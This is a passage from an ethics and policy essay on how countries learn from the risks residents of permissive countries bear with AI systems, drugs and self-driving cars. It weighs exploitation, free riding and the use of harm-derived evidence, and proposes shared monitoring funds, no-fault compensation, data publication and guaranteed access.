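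Learning from the risks people bear in permissive countries is closer to what philosophers call structural exploitation than to a single unfair deal. Governments and companies in rich countries largely decide which AI systems get careful testing and on whom, and poorer countries have little say, even though no strict government set the terms on which permissive countries bought the systems. Philosophers disagree about whether exploitation can be unintentional. Even if it can't, an arrangement that leaves the same people unprotected year after year is unfair.

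### Evidence from harm that someone could have prevented

Suppose a company or government did wrong and people were hurt. One view is that using the resulting evidence endorses the wrong, or at least rewards it. The opposite view is that ignoring the evidence would waste it and let the same thing happen to others.

Using evidence does not mean endorsing how it was produced. The National Transportation Safety Board used Uber's own data to explain the Tempe crash and to criticise Uber. A better objection is that using the evidence can reward the company that imposed the risk, but this depends on what the evidence is used for. A regulator that refuses a product because of deaths abroad gives the company no reason to cause more deaths. If it instead approves a drug based on a foreign trial that its own law would have forbidden, the company has gained from avoiding that law, and others may copy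 it.

Regulators should therefore be free to use any reliable evidence to issue a warning, but more reluctant to let a company profit from evidence it obtained by mistreating people. The hard case is a trial that mistreated its participants but showed that a drug saves lives. Ignoring the result would harm patients who had nothing to do with the trial. It would be better to use the result but penalise the company, perhaps by fining it or letting competitors rely on the same data.

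The argument from waste has a limit too, because learning from a death does not make it acceptable, just as a good safety rule does not justify the accident that prompted it. A government that starts to count foreign injuries as useful may also become less willing to help prevent them.

Victims' families deserve to be heard on whether this is fair. Megan Garcia testified for California's chatbot law after her son's death, and the Raines put their son's conversations into a public complaint. Other families may want privacy, and regulators can usually respect that. Regulators need to know that a chatbot discussed methods of suicide with a child, but they don't need to make the messages public.

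### What strict countries pay and supply

Strict countries can make the same accusation against permissive ones, because their residents wait for useful products while permissive countries benefit from the stricter testing. Both claims are partly true. Americans once waited years for drugs that Britons already had, and European heart doctors relied on American stent trials.

Dutch drivers benefited in the same way from the countries that resisted Tesla's software, because the more cautious version those countries obtained replaced the one the Dutch already had.

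Delaying a drug and testing it do not count equally, however. Patients suffer when they go without a drug, but their wait produces no knowledge about it unless someone uses them as a comparison group, as a German researcher tried and failed to do with thalidomide. By the standard of fair play, a country contributes to the safety of others by paying for trials, writing standards that others can adopt and publishing what it finds, but not through the suffering that its caution causes at home.

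Rich countries learn from each other's risks, and who learns from whom depends on the product. The United States has supplied much of the early experience with new drugs and self-driving cars, and many of the trials and crash reports that other countries use. It would be hard to show that Europe as a whole is exploiting the United States, or the reverse. Poorer countries also benefit, since many of their regulators rely on assessments by larger agencies. But injuries to their own patients are less likely to be recorded, so those injuries have less influence on what anyone learns.

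### Remedies

The free-riding complaint is a reason to share the cost of monitoring. Countries that use foreign safety records could help pay for them, in proportion to how many of their own residents will probably use the product. This would fund the records without paying anyone to take more risks. It would also improve the evidence, since a permissive country has little reason to spend much on data that mostly helps others.

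For poorer countries, Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose that the development banks and charities behind many AI projects require independent evaluation and pay for it. They argue that auditors will appear once someone pays for audits. Brazil's national AI plan assigns less than 0.5% of its roughly $4.25 billion to oversight, or at most about $21 million. Funders would also have to insist on publication, since two of the three full audits Eticas carried out in Latin America remain unreleased.

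Compensation mainly addresses the complaint about consent. It can't make a pedestrian's exposure to the risk voluntary, but it can keep someone who never agreed to that risk from bearing the whole loss. The company should normally pay, because it chose to release the product and expected to profit. Courts handle this badly when a product slightly raises a common risk, since nobody can prove which injuries it caused. A fund that pays without proof of fault would reach more people. It could also require a report on each case, whereas a private settlement can keep the evidence secret. But it would lose the disclosure that lawsuits force on companies, which is how the public learned how often OpenAI's system had flagged Adam Raine's messages, so the fund should have the power to demand internal records.

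Publishing the data addresses the argument from waste and fills the gap in van de Poel's conditions. The people whose use produced the data have the best claim to see them, including the software version and the number of people exposed. Publication makes free riding easier, because nobody can charge for a public record. In Callander and Harstad's model, easier copying can discourage experiments. This effect matters less here, since governments usually allow products early for other reasons, but it is why publication and shared funding work better together than separately. A group of countries could share its confidential files only with members that help pay. Klosko sees little problem with asking people to contribute to a benefit they chose and could have gone without.

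Early or guaranteed access answers the charge of exploitation by giving the people who bore the risk a fairer share of the gains. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors are already expected to arrange access after a trial for participants who still need the treatment, and researchers may study vulnerable groups only if those groups stand to benefit. The World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024) describes a new emphasis on how research distributes its benefits, risks and burdens. Israel was able to bargain, and received early vaccine doses in return for its data. Poorer countries can seldom negotiate such terms, so sponsors would need to promise a supply, a price and a duration before the first person enrols.

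Access to a product has no value if the product turns out to be harmful. In that case, the people who took the risk should be the first to hear of the danger and to get the corrected version, and the maker should pay for their care. Correcting an AI system would include making it work in the languages and conditions in which it failed, even if the customers who need this are too few or too poor to justify the expense.
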